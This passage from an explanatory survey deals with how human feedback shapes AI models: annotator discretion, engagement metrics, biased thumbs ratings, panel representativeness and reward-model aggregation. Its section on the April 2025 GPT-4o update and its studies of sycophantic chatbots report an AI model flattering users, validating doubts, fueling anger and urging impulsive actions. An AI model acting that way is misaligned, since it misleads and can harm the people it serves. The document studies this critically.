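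That example is difficult for the scheme because who won is a matter of fact, as Coyne acknowledges, and a representative panel could still vote for refusal. Coyne replies that the decision to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy. But somebody, usually the developer, first has to classify the prompt as a political controversy instead of a factual question, and that judgment may decide the outcome before any annotator sees the prompt. Coyne notes the related problem that someone must decide how much weight each kind of judgment gets, and proposes choosing among the same three roles again, which leaves open who makes that choice.

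### How much written principles leave open

Even annotators who want only to follow the guidelines may find that the guidelines don't settle the matter. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often this happens. They borrow the idea of discretion from legal theory, where it describes the room that a judge has when the law doesn't dictate a decision. For any pair of responses, they distinguish three situations:

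- Consensus: at least one principle favors one response, and none favors the other. If a user asks whom to call in an emergency in the US, "911" is better than "You should call the emergency telephone number".
- Conflict: at least two principles favor different responses. For a headache, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" fits better with a principle of referring people to experts.
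- Indifference: no principle favors either response. If a user asks how to stay healthy, the principles give no reason to choose between a balanced meal and regular exercise.

Buyl and colleagues examined human comparisons from two public datasets, the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither comes with a complete list of the principles behind it, so they took 21 short principles from an earlier project, such as being as helpful as possible and not endorsing cruelty. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair fit each principle better, or whether neither did.

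| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Share of consensus pairs in which annotators chose the other response | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The principles failed to settle about half the pairs in one dataset and 61% in the other. The principles conflict on the question about converting a friend to atheism, which comes from HH-RLHF. One of the two responses asks whether it would help to know how belief in God can be good for the friend. The other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. GPT-4o judged the first better at balancing both sides and avoiding harm, and the second more helpful and obedient. The annotator chose the first, but the dataset doesn't record why.

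Buyl and colleagues call an annotator's choice "arbitrary" when it goes against a consensus among the 21 principles. That seems too strong, because the annotators weren't working from these principles. A consensus can also rest on a single principle while the other 20 favor neither option, and each principle favored neither option in more than half of the pairs.

The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's judgment, so it is unsurprising that GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time when the researchers asked it simply to pick the better response. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 did so 15.6% of the time. These models could decline to choose, so their figures may leave out close calls on which the human annotators had to pick a response.

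Guessing could also explain the human figure. A guess goes against the consensus half the time, so annotators would reach 28.9% if they guessed on 58% of the choices and followed the consensus on the rest. But two reward models that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF went against the consensus in 22% and 23% of cases. If guessing were the only cause of the annotators' departures, these would mostly have canceled out in training. Some of the departures therefore probably follow a pattern, perhaps because the annotators cared about something missing from the list, although the reward models also make errors of their own.

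A longer list of principles might not help much. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles would reduce indifference but probably create more conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that no list can settle every case. A clearly worded principle can still leave open which features of a case matter and how much weight the principle carries against others. The label then depends on something else, such as an instruction to annotators, a rule for breaking ties or the way the developer combines answers, and the label itself doesn't show which.

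Razeghi's paper builds on the findings of Buyl and colleagues but weakens their category of consensus. If every principle needs interpretation, GPT-4o's reading is only one of several possible, and an annotator who departs from it may have read the principle differently. Buyl and colleagues concede that even "reject cruelty" can require discretion. Razeghi nevertheless describes such annotators as misreading or ignoring the principles, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument.

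Razeghi wants developers to record why one principle prevailed over another, as judges do in their opinions. This would make decisions easier to review, although the experiment with secretly switched choices suggests that annotators' explanations aren't always reliable. Developers can also look for patterns across many choices, as Buyl and colleagues did by counting how often each principle won when it conflicted with another. In HH-RLHF, no principle won every time, but rejecting conspiracy theories usually won, while being helpful and protecting free speech usually lost. This is roughly what one would expect from data about harmlessness.

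### When people know they are training an AI

People may think about what an AI should do for everyone even when nobody asks them to. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leaves both players with nothing, so a second player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

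WashU's account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Players who believed their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often than others did. They continued to do so after the researchers told them their choices no longer trained it.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, describes two such experiments in more detail. Each player responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other people. Players in the training group saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from their responses.

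In the first experiment, with 213 people, the training group expected to face the AI in a later session. They rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, possibly because they hoped for better offers later. The second experiment, with about 335 people, included a group who learned that only others would face the AI. These players had nothing to gain from training it, but they rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves.

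Treiman and colleagues treat the change as a bias, because AI developers often assume that training data show how people normally behave. It is a bias for a developer who wants to predict how people bargain. But a player who rejects $2 may be giving a considered answer about how an AI should treat everyone. That answer may be more useful than the player's normal behavior to a developer building an AI that makes offers. The second experiment supports this interpretation.

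The effect persisted, which counts against this explanation, because someone who rejects $2 only to teach an AI should start accepting such offers again when the teaching ends. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, connects the result with habit formation and doubts that players were thinking about future consequences. But thinking about fairness might also have changed what players were willing to accept for themselves. The researchers didn't ask players about their motives.

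In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to separate intuition from deliberation. In three experiments, players trained an AI that would respond in a later session to offers from them or from other people. A player who wanted to earn as much as possible would accept low offers, which would also teach the AI to accept them later. Players rejected unfair offers instead, and the researchers conclude that players relied more on intuition. This shows that players weren't maximizing their earnings, but someone who had thought carefully and decided that an AI should refuse unfair offers would also have rejected them.

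Other features of the 2023 experiments make the motive hard to identify. Rejecting a $3 offer cost a player at most 15 cents, so acting on principle was cheap. The webcam picture may have made players feel watched, and nobody told them how the AI would learn from their choices. In a clearer test, researchers would explain how the AI learns, ask players directly how it should behave, and check whether their choices in the game match their answers.

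The evidence doesn't yet show whether these players acted from habit or conviction. Paid annotators usually know they are training an AI, so a developer who wants to know their personal preferences can't assume their answers are free of this effect.

### What developers disclose about the task

Outsiders can't tell which question annotators answered unless developers publish the instructions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF resembles both survey research, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgments, and content moderation, because the result determines what a system may say.

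These practices call for different instructions. Telling poll respondents which opinions count as good would ruin the poll, but content moderators need rules to make consistent decisions. In RLHF, developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behavior, then filter out or average away much of their disagreement. This is reasonable if the raters are supposed to extend the developer's judgment, but misleading if the developer presents the results as what people in general prefer.

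D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current RLHF falls short of established survey standards. It is often unclear whether the questions measure what they are supposed to and which population the raters represent. They also criticize how developers combine and interpret the answers. Viewed as content moderation, RLHF is difficult to scrutinize because its rules are embedded in the trained system. Someone whose post is removed can ask the platform which rule it broke, but a user whose assistant avoids a subject may have no comparable rule to challenge.

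They also read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward to trace how the company's explanations of its design changed. They conclude that current disclosures about RLHF don't give outsiders enough information to evaluate the deployed systems from different points of view. Such an evaluation would have to cover at least the two stages they examine most closely: how the company selects raters and what it tells them to do.

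OpenAI has published more in the past. The 2022 InstructGPT paper included excerpts from the labeling instructions, described how the company screened annotators, and reported the results of a voluntary survey of their demographics. Coyne used these details to identify where the project mixed different roles.

A published list of principles is not enough to show how annotators made their choices. In the data that Buyl and colleagues studied, the principles left about half or more of the choices open. Readers can learn from a behavior specification how a company wants its assistant to behave, but they would also need to know whether annotators had to follow it and what annotators did when its principles conflicted.

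Companies have some reasons to keep labeling instructions private. Many regard their human data as a competitive advantage, and detailed safety instructions might help people get around a system's restrictions. Neither reason seems strong enough to justify withholding whether a company asked annotators to state their own preferences, apply its policy, or judge on behalf of everyone.

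## Feedback from people using a product

Annotators usually judge responses to other people's questions. The people who asked those questions know better what they needed, and a company with millions of users can collect their reactions at almost no cost. But most of those reactions are clicks, retries and ratings that people produce while trying to get something else done.

### What people do, say and would endorse

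A person's revealed preferences are those their behavior suggests, such as a liking for the videos they watch to the end. Their stated preferences are those they report, and their reflective preferences are those they would stand by after thinking it over. Nobody can record reflective preferences directly. Behavior and survey answers are both evidence of them, but people can answer a survey as hastily as they click.

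| Action | Kind of preference | Usual reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Stated | The response was good or bad | The user liked or disliked the news it contained |
| Click | Revealed | The user wants this content | The headline was misleading |
| Editing a draft | Revealed | The draft was wrong | The user's plans changed |
| Retry | Revealed | The response was bad | The user wanted a second option |
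| Continued use | Revealed | The product is valuable | The user has a habit, or no alternative |

A typed correction, such as "make it shorter", is also a stated preference, but only about the response at hand.

### When more use means less benefit

Platforms that rank posts or videos rely mostly on revealed preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this can go wrong even if a company cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to the host of a party where a guest has absentmindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may be hoping that the host won't refill it, though refilling a bowl of salad would be fine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

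1. A company can see how long people stay but has little data on how much they benefit.
2. People sometimes choose things in the moment that they don't want on reflection.
3. Longer use can therefore come from better content or from content that is harder to put down.
4. A company that selects content for longer use may therefore make its users worse off without noticing.

In their model, a person views one item after another. After each item, they still want more with probability q. Once they have had enough, each item draws them into another with probability p anyway. An item is worth v on average while they want it and nothing afterward, and the time it takes is worth 1. On average,

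items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The person views 5 items and gains 10. If the company finds content that holds their interest longer, raising q to 8/9, they view 9 items and gain 18. If it instead finds content that is harder to put down, raising p to 0.8, they also view 9 items but gain only 6. The company sees the same increase in use in both cases. If p keeps rising, use in this version of the model peaks at 15 items, where the person gains nothing. Beyond that, they stop visiting.

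The abrupt exit happens only if people foresee how long they will stay. Someone who never learns to foresee this would keep coming back, and the company would get no warning.

The second premise is the most debatable. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. But they also choose to count only the preferences of a person's forward-looking side. A person who calls an evening of videos a waste may feel guilty about time they enjoyed. Part of the conclusion holds without this premise, because people may also use a product longer when it takes longer to give them what they came for. For example, an assistant that needs six messages to do the work of two would look more popular.

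Selecting for engagement can still serve users well. If no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable, selecting for longer use is nearly the best a company can do for them.

An obvious remedy is to ask people. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend surveys mainly as a check on behavioral data, since companies get far fewer survey answers than clicks. If changes that lengthen visits also lower satisfaction, the company should rely less on visit length. But surveys can mislead too. Minimizing the time people regret spending on a product isn't a sensible goal, because a company could eliminate that time by driving people away. People may also form their answers on the spot, as annotators do, and what they say they want can itself be problematic.

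### Posts people engage with and posts they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the behavior of 806 Twitter users with what they said they wanted. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers mixed these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

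People rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and these tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for politics, people's behavior didn't match what they said they wanted. Neither difference is large, and the overall result suggests that engagement is a tolerable guide to much of what people want from a feed.

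Milli and colleagues then built a hypothetical feed for each person from the ten tweets they said they wanted most. These feeds contained less anger and partisan content than the engagement feed, mostly because they left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Someone who thinks a good feed should expose people to opposing views would not call these feeds an improvement.

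The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that people want to read. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without adding content from the reader's own side. Northwestern University (2026) reports a later experiment with a feed that ranked toxic posts and the most prolific posters lower. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

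Votes on answers are another kind of engagement. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. Language models were then asked to write answers at each level. For higher levels, the models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among real answers, however, those with more votes tended to have emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes.

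In a separate test, 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from the same platforms. They preferred the AI answer in 60% of comparisons, although they thought it looked more human in only 7%. So annotators often liked answers whose most distinctive feature didn't attract votes. This hints that annotators and platform users reward different things, but the comparison is indirect because nobody posted the AI answers to see how many votes they would get, and annotators didn't choose between popular and unpopular real answers. An answer can also get votes because it appeared early or its author is well known.

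AI judges predicted the votes poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real ranking and 0 is no relation, four of them scored between −0.13 and 0.18. A developer who replaces user feedback with an AI judge shouldn't assume that the two agree.

### The users who don't press the button

Thumbs buttons let people rate a product directly, but few do. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant, 100 press a button and 80 of those press thumbs-up. The developer sees 80% approval, but based on the ratings alone, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all 9,900 who didn't respond were dissatisfied, to 99.8%, if all of them were satisfied. The range would be just as wide with a million users and the same response rate.

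To narrow the range of possible satisfaction rates, the developer has to assume how likely satisfied users are to press a feedback button compared with dissatisfied users. Suppose a product receives 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. If dissatisfied users are four times as likely to press, the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users overall is 80 to 5, so 94% are satisfied. If satisfied users are four times as likely to press, the ratio is 20 to 20, so 50% are satisfied.

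Asking a random sample works better. If the developer asks 400 randomly chosen users and 200 answer, 160 of them favorably, then between 40% and 90% of the 400 are satisfied. That range is wide, but each further answer narrows it.

Developers often use ratings only to compare two versions of a product. The bias cancels out if it is the same for both versions, but it may differ. For example, a warmer assistant could get a higher approval rate by encouraging contented users to press thumbs-up, even if no more users were satisfied.

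### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses and had probably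 amplified the shift. It did not report how the model behaved with the thumbs signal alone, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these warnings because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

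The trial was a weak check on the training. OpenAI's trials look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. If training pushes a model toward whatever earns a thumbs-up, the model will tend to pass a test that counts them. The testers had an independent view and could explain what bothered them, while a thumbs rating gives no reason. OpenAI's behavior specification, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the company also already had a written standard to test against.

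By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company then made several commitments:

- to test for sycophancy before releases;
- to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good;
- to give more weight to hands-on testing;
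- to let some users try new versions early and comment on them;
- to announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations.

In its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what people want on reflection, but it is harder to train on than a thumbs-up for a single response, because a user's satisfaction after three months may depend on hundreds of responses.

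### Whether people still reward flattery

More recent experiments suggest that people like agreement only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. After people said which way they were leaning, some discussed the decision with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the sycophantic one.

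People rated the sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, while the sycophantic one had no clear effect and, in this case, did not get better ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models. All of them favored the user's leaning, but they had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

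By contrast, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

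These results are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, and they suggest that current models may already be about as agreeable as people like. The other experiment included less agreeable AIs. The studies also asked different questions, and a person may want to keep talking to someone who isn't especially useful. Neither study used thumbs ratings from a real product, so a developer who trains on such ratings would still need to test for flattery separately.

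A rating also comes too early to capture some kinds of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 2,000 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they would have had no reason to press thumbs-down. More rarely, people sent a message that the AI had drafted and regretted it afterward. The researchers could count these cases only when the person came back to the same conversation and said so.

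### Why chatbot users say so little

Users seldom use the chat itself to explain what they want. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, only 3.9% of which contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced with chatbots, and identified four barriers to giving feedback. They then built FeedbackGPT, a prototype that changes ChatGPT's interface but not the underlying model.

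- **Common ground.** The assistant loses track of the goal, and users start again or give up. FeedbackGPT lets them attach comments to particular passages, much like the highlighting tools for recruited annotators, and undo a step without losing the conversation.
- **Verifiability.** Users can't easily tell whether an answer is true or whether the assistant has understood a correction. The prototype can explain how it interpreted their feedback and display two versions side by side.
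- **Communication.** Users know that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the assistant doesn't ask. In a separate panel, the model asks them short clarifying questions.
- **Informativeness.** Users give too little detail, often just repeating the request. FeedbackGPT offers reusable instructions and suggests improvements to a message before the user sends it.

Twenty people then used both ChatGPT and FeedbackGPT, each for at least 20 minutes, to write texts such as a fellowship application.

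| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the text (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |

The differences in clarity, satisfaction and productivity were not significant. People gave more specific feedback but did not feel that this improved the text, and nine of the 20 said that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The software added highlighted passages to their messages, so if the character count includes those passages, people typed fewer characters than were counted.

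People correct a chatbot to get a better answer. If highlighting and commenting don't produce one, they will probably stop doing it once the study is over. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on the highlights and comments, but they did not try this. Such data also leave out the people who gave up. One experienced user said it was often faster to finish the work alone than to keep prompting. A conversation abandoned for that reason might look short and successful in the company's records.

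### Consent

Users may not know that their reactions can train the system. Sharma and colleagues interviewed five inexperienced chatbot users, who often abandoned a task because they didn't realize they could give feedback. One said, "It never asked me to." The interviews were about correcting an assistant, not training it, and five people are too few to show how common this is. But people who don't know they can give feedback probably haven't thought about where it goes. Sharma and colleagues also criticize thumbs buttons because they give users no information about how a company uses their ratings.

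Somebody who presses thumbs-up is at least sending the company a message, though they may not know that it could become a reward signal. Somebody who types "wrong, try again" is talking to the assistant, but researchers have already turned such remarks into training data. Clicks and time spent aren't messages, and a user can withhold them only by leaving. Agreeing to use a product is therefore weak evidence that a person has agreed to let AI systems learn from each of these actions. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI described the new thumbs signal a week after the release and admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes.

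People who know that a thumbs-up may shape future responses can give more considered ratings. Telling them might change their behavior, as it did in the ultimatum game, but that is a poor reason for a company not to tell them.

Sharma and colleagues recommend showing people how a company uses their feedback, and expect this to increase how much they give. Their prototype didn't include this. A company could test the idea by placing a short notice next to the thumbs buttons for a random half of its users. The notice would let them choose whether their feedback only corrects the current answer or also helps train the next model. The share of users choosing the first option would show how far the company had been relying on permission users did not mean to give.

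## Who is asked and how their answers are combined

A developer who collects feedback only from users hears nothing from people who never touch the product but live with its results. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, mention AI tools that write up doctors' appointments. Clinicians use these tools, but patients suffer if the notes get a medication wrong. The developer of such a tool could ask at least five groups:

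| Group | For the medical tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Clinicians who work with it | Patients are missing |
| Paid annotators | People hired to compare sample notes | They have no stake in the notes, and the pay influences who applies |
| Representative sample | Adults who match the census on traits such as age and gender | Most know little about the tool, and small groups have few members in the sample |
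| People affected | Patients as well as clinicians | They are hard to reach and may not know that a tool wrote the notes |
| Anyone who reports | Whoever files a complaint | Nobody knows how many others had the same problem and kept quiet |

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) reports on a Berkeley workshop that discussed this choice. Records of real use show what people do with a system, but not why they do it or what results. Researchers can ask about both in a study, but the more they control the task, the less it resembles ordinary use.

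Pay may also affect who takes part. Academic studies typically offer up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. The workshop couldn't determine the effect, but low pay presumably favors people with spare time or few better-paid options. Matching a sample to the census on age and gender wouldn't correct for that.

Polls share this weakness, and Dai would not trust their results beyond one significant figure. Polls can still reveal large differences between groups. For example, AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude are generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans is generally negative, so a company that surveyed only its users would miss the public's negative view.

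Matias and Price (2025) note in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* that people affected by AI systems have also demanded a part in evaluating them. One way to include them is to let anyone report a problem, which can reveal issues no survey would have asked about. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about becoming attached to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024. A 2025 report put companionship and social-emotional issues at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, which made the subject look minor.

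Posts are a poor guide to how common something is, because people post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Posts about programming became rarer over the three years, quite possibly because using ChatGPT for it had become routine. Reddit's users also skew young, male, white and educated.

Social media works best for exposing problems that affect many people and are easy to show. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 affected many users, and screenshots of it were funny or alarming. A fault that harms only a small group may never attract attention. Dai and colleagues therefore propose permanent systems that collect individual reports and look for patterns, much as the US does for vaccine side effects. Doctors noticed early on that heart inflammation seemed common after COVID-19 vaccination, but only a later analysis of the reports showed that the problem appeared to be limited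 to younger men. Breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start might have revealed this sooner. Interpreting such reports still requires assumptions about who files them, for the same reason that thumbs-up ratings don't reveal how many users are satisfied.

### How PRISM chose and questioned people

Early preference data came from few people. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, contains about 169,000 comparisons from 115 annotators. Kirk and colleagues designed the PRISM dataset to include a wider range of people and to record who gave each answer.

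The 1,500 participants were recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and earned £9 an hour. The UK and US samples were matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, 33 separate national studies had quotas so that people from countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. Participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

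Participants first completed a survey about their background and values. They rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were in an AI, and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. Each person was then asked to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Afterward they rated the model they preferred on the same qualities and explained what was good or missing. These ratings were only weakly related to the importance ratings they gave in the survey.

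The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these regional shifts may be due to chance, because even random groups of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings. The ranking also depended on the subject. Claude 2, for example, did better in the open conversations than in the controversial ones. But people disagreed even when they asked nearly the same question. In one cluster of prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, and they liked different responses.

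Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small panel picked one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people from the representative samples, as well as panels of 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model it rated highest, and the researchers checked how other people had rated that model. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. In the US, panels of men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size.

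More surprisingly, the choices of all-white panels seemed to suit the US sample as a whole slightly better than those of representative panels, but suited non-white people worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels.

No model was most people's favorite. In the US, the most popular one ranked first 45% of the time when shown with up to three others, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Whichever model a developer chooses, more than half of the people will prefer another of the models shown. There could still be a compromise that most people would accept, because a model that ranks first 45% of the time could beat each rival in a direct comparison.

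### Options that never appear

Recruiting annotators carefully can't help if the responses they compare are all alike. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular responses, annotators can only choose among those, and it will look from the data as if everybody wants secular comfort.

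In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared two responses that expressed opposite values and a third that balanced them. The fourth was a Llama model's standard response.

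The analysis uses two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's choices in every country were spread widely around the middle of both. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their responses fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had scores within the models' range. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

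The figure of 41% probably exaggerates the gap, because each person's position rests on few choices. If the requests were divided evenly, each person made about seven choices per dimension, and fewer counted for people who sometimes picked the Llama response, which the main analysis leaves out. People who chose at random among the three prepared responses would score 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but about a third of them would score more than 0.15 away from the middle. Some of the spread among people is therefore noise, while the models' positions are averages over many more responses.

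When a model wrote four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values, because the same values can be expressed in many different words.

As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for all four responses at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The figures rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither.

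They also tested whether training could use the difference. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose whichever response better expressed a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on these choices barely moved toward the value when the responses were sampled independently, even from 21 different models. When one model had written deliberately varied responses, GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model to the original about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o stood in for the annotators, the experiment shows what models can learn from a set of responses, not what people would choose. It still shows that adding annotators or models won't fix a narrow set of options.

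Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators earned $28–90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree.

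The instruction leaves the definition of "diverse" to a model, which still omitted traditional or survival values from about half the sets. A developer could also let annotators rewrite a response, as the web designers did with generated pages, so that someone who wanted a prayer could write one.

### Five people and three responses

A missing option can change the result even if nobody would have chosen it. Suppose a model writes three responses to the grieving user. Response A is secular, B is mostly secular but mentions faith as a possible source of comfort, and C is religious throughout. Three people rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

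A Borda count gives each response 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

| Response | From the three people | From the two people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

With A, B and C as the options, B wins by 7 points to 6 over A. If the model never writes C, the same people choose between A and B, and A wins by 3 votes to 2. The winner changes even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and C was nobody's favorite.

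C affects the result because two of the five people rank it between B and A. Each of them therefore puts B two places above A, which gives B a 4-point advantage in total. The other three rank A one place above B, which gives A a 3-point advantage. A Borda count in effect treats a larger gap in rank as a stronger preference. That may be right here, as the two people seem to mind A more than the other three mind B. But the gap also depends on which other responses are on the list, so whoever writes the list can influence which response wins.

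Voters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who prefer A pretend to like B least, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A wins.

### How a reward model combines people

The standard method of training a reward model on comparisons works much like a Borda count, a way of counting votes in an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds whenever there is hidden context, such as annotators' religion or income.

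Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores rank the responses by their average win rate. In the example, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, averaging 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, averaging 70%. These averages are the Borda totals, 6 and 7, divided by 10.

Fitting the formula to these percentages gives B a lead over A of about 0.3. The reward model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% would. When C is left out, A leads by 0.4. Collecting more comparisons from the same people wouldn't remove the error, because one score per response can't represent two groups with different rankings.

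In practice, a model writes some kinds of responses more often than others, so the pairs don't come up equally often. If annotators see A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A takes the lead again. The winner therefore depends on both whether C appears and how often.

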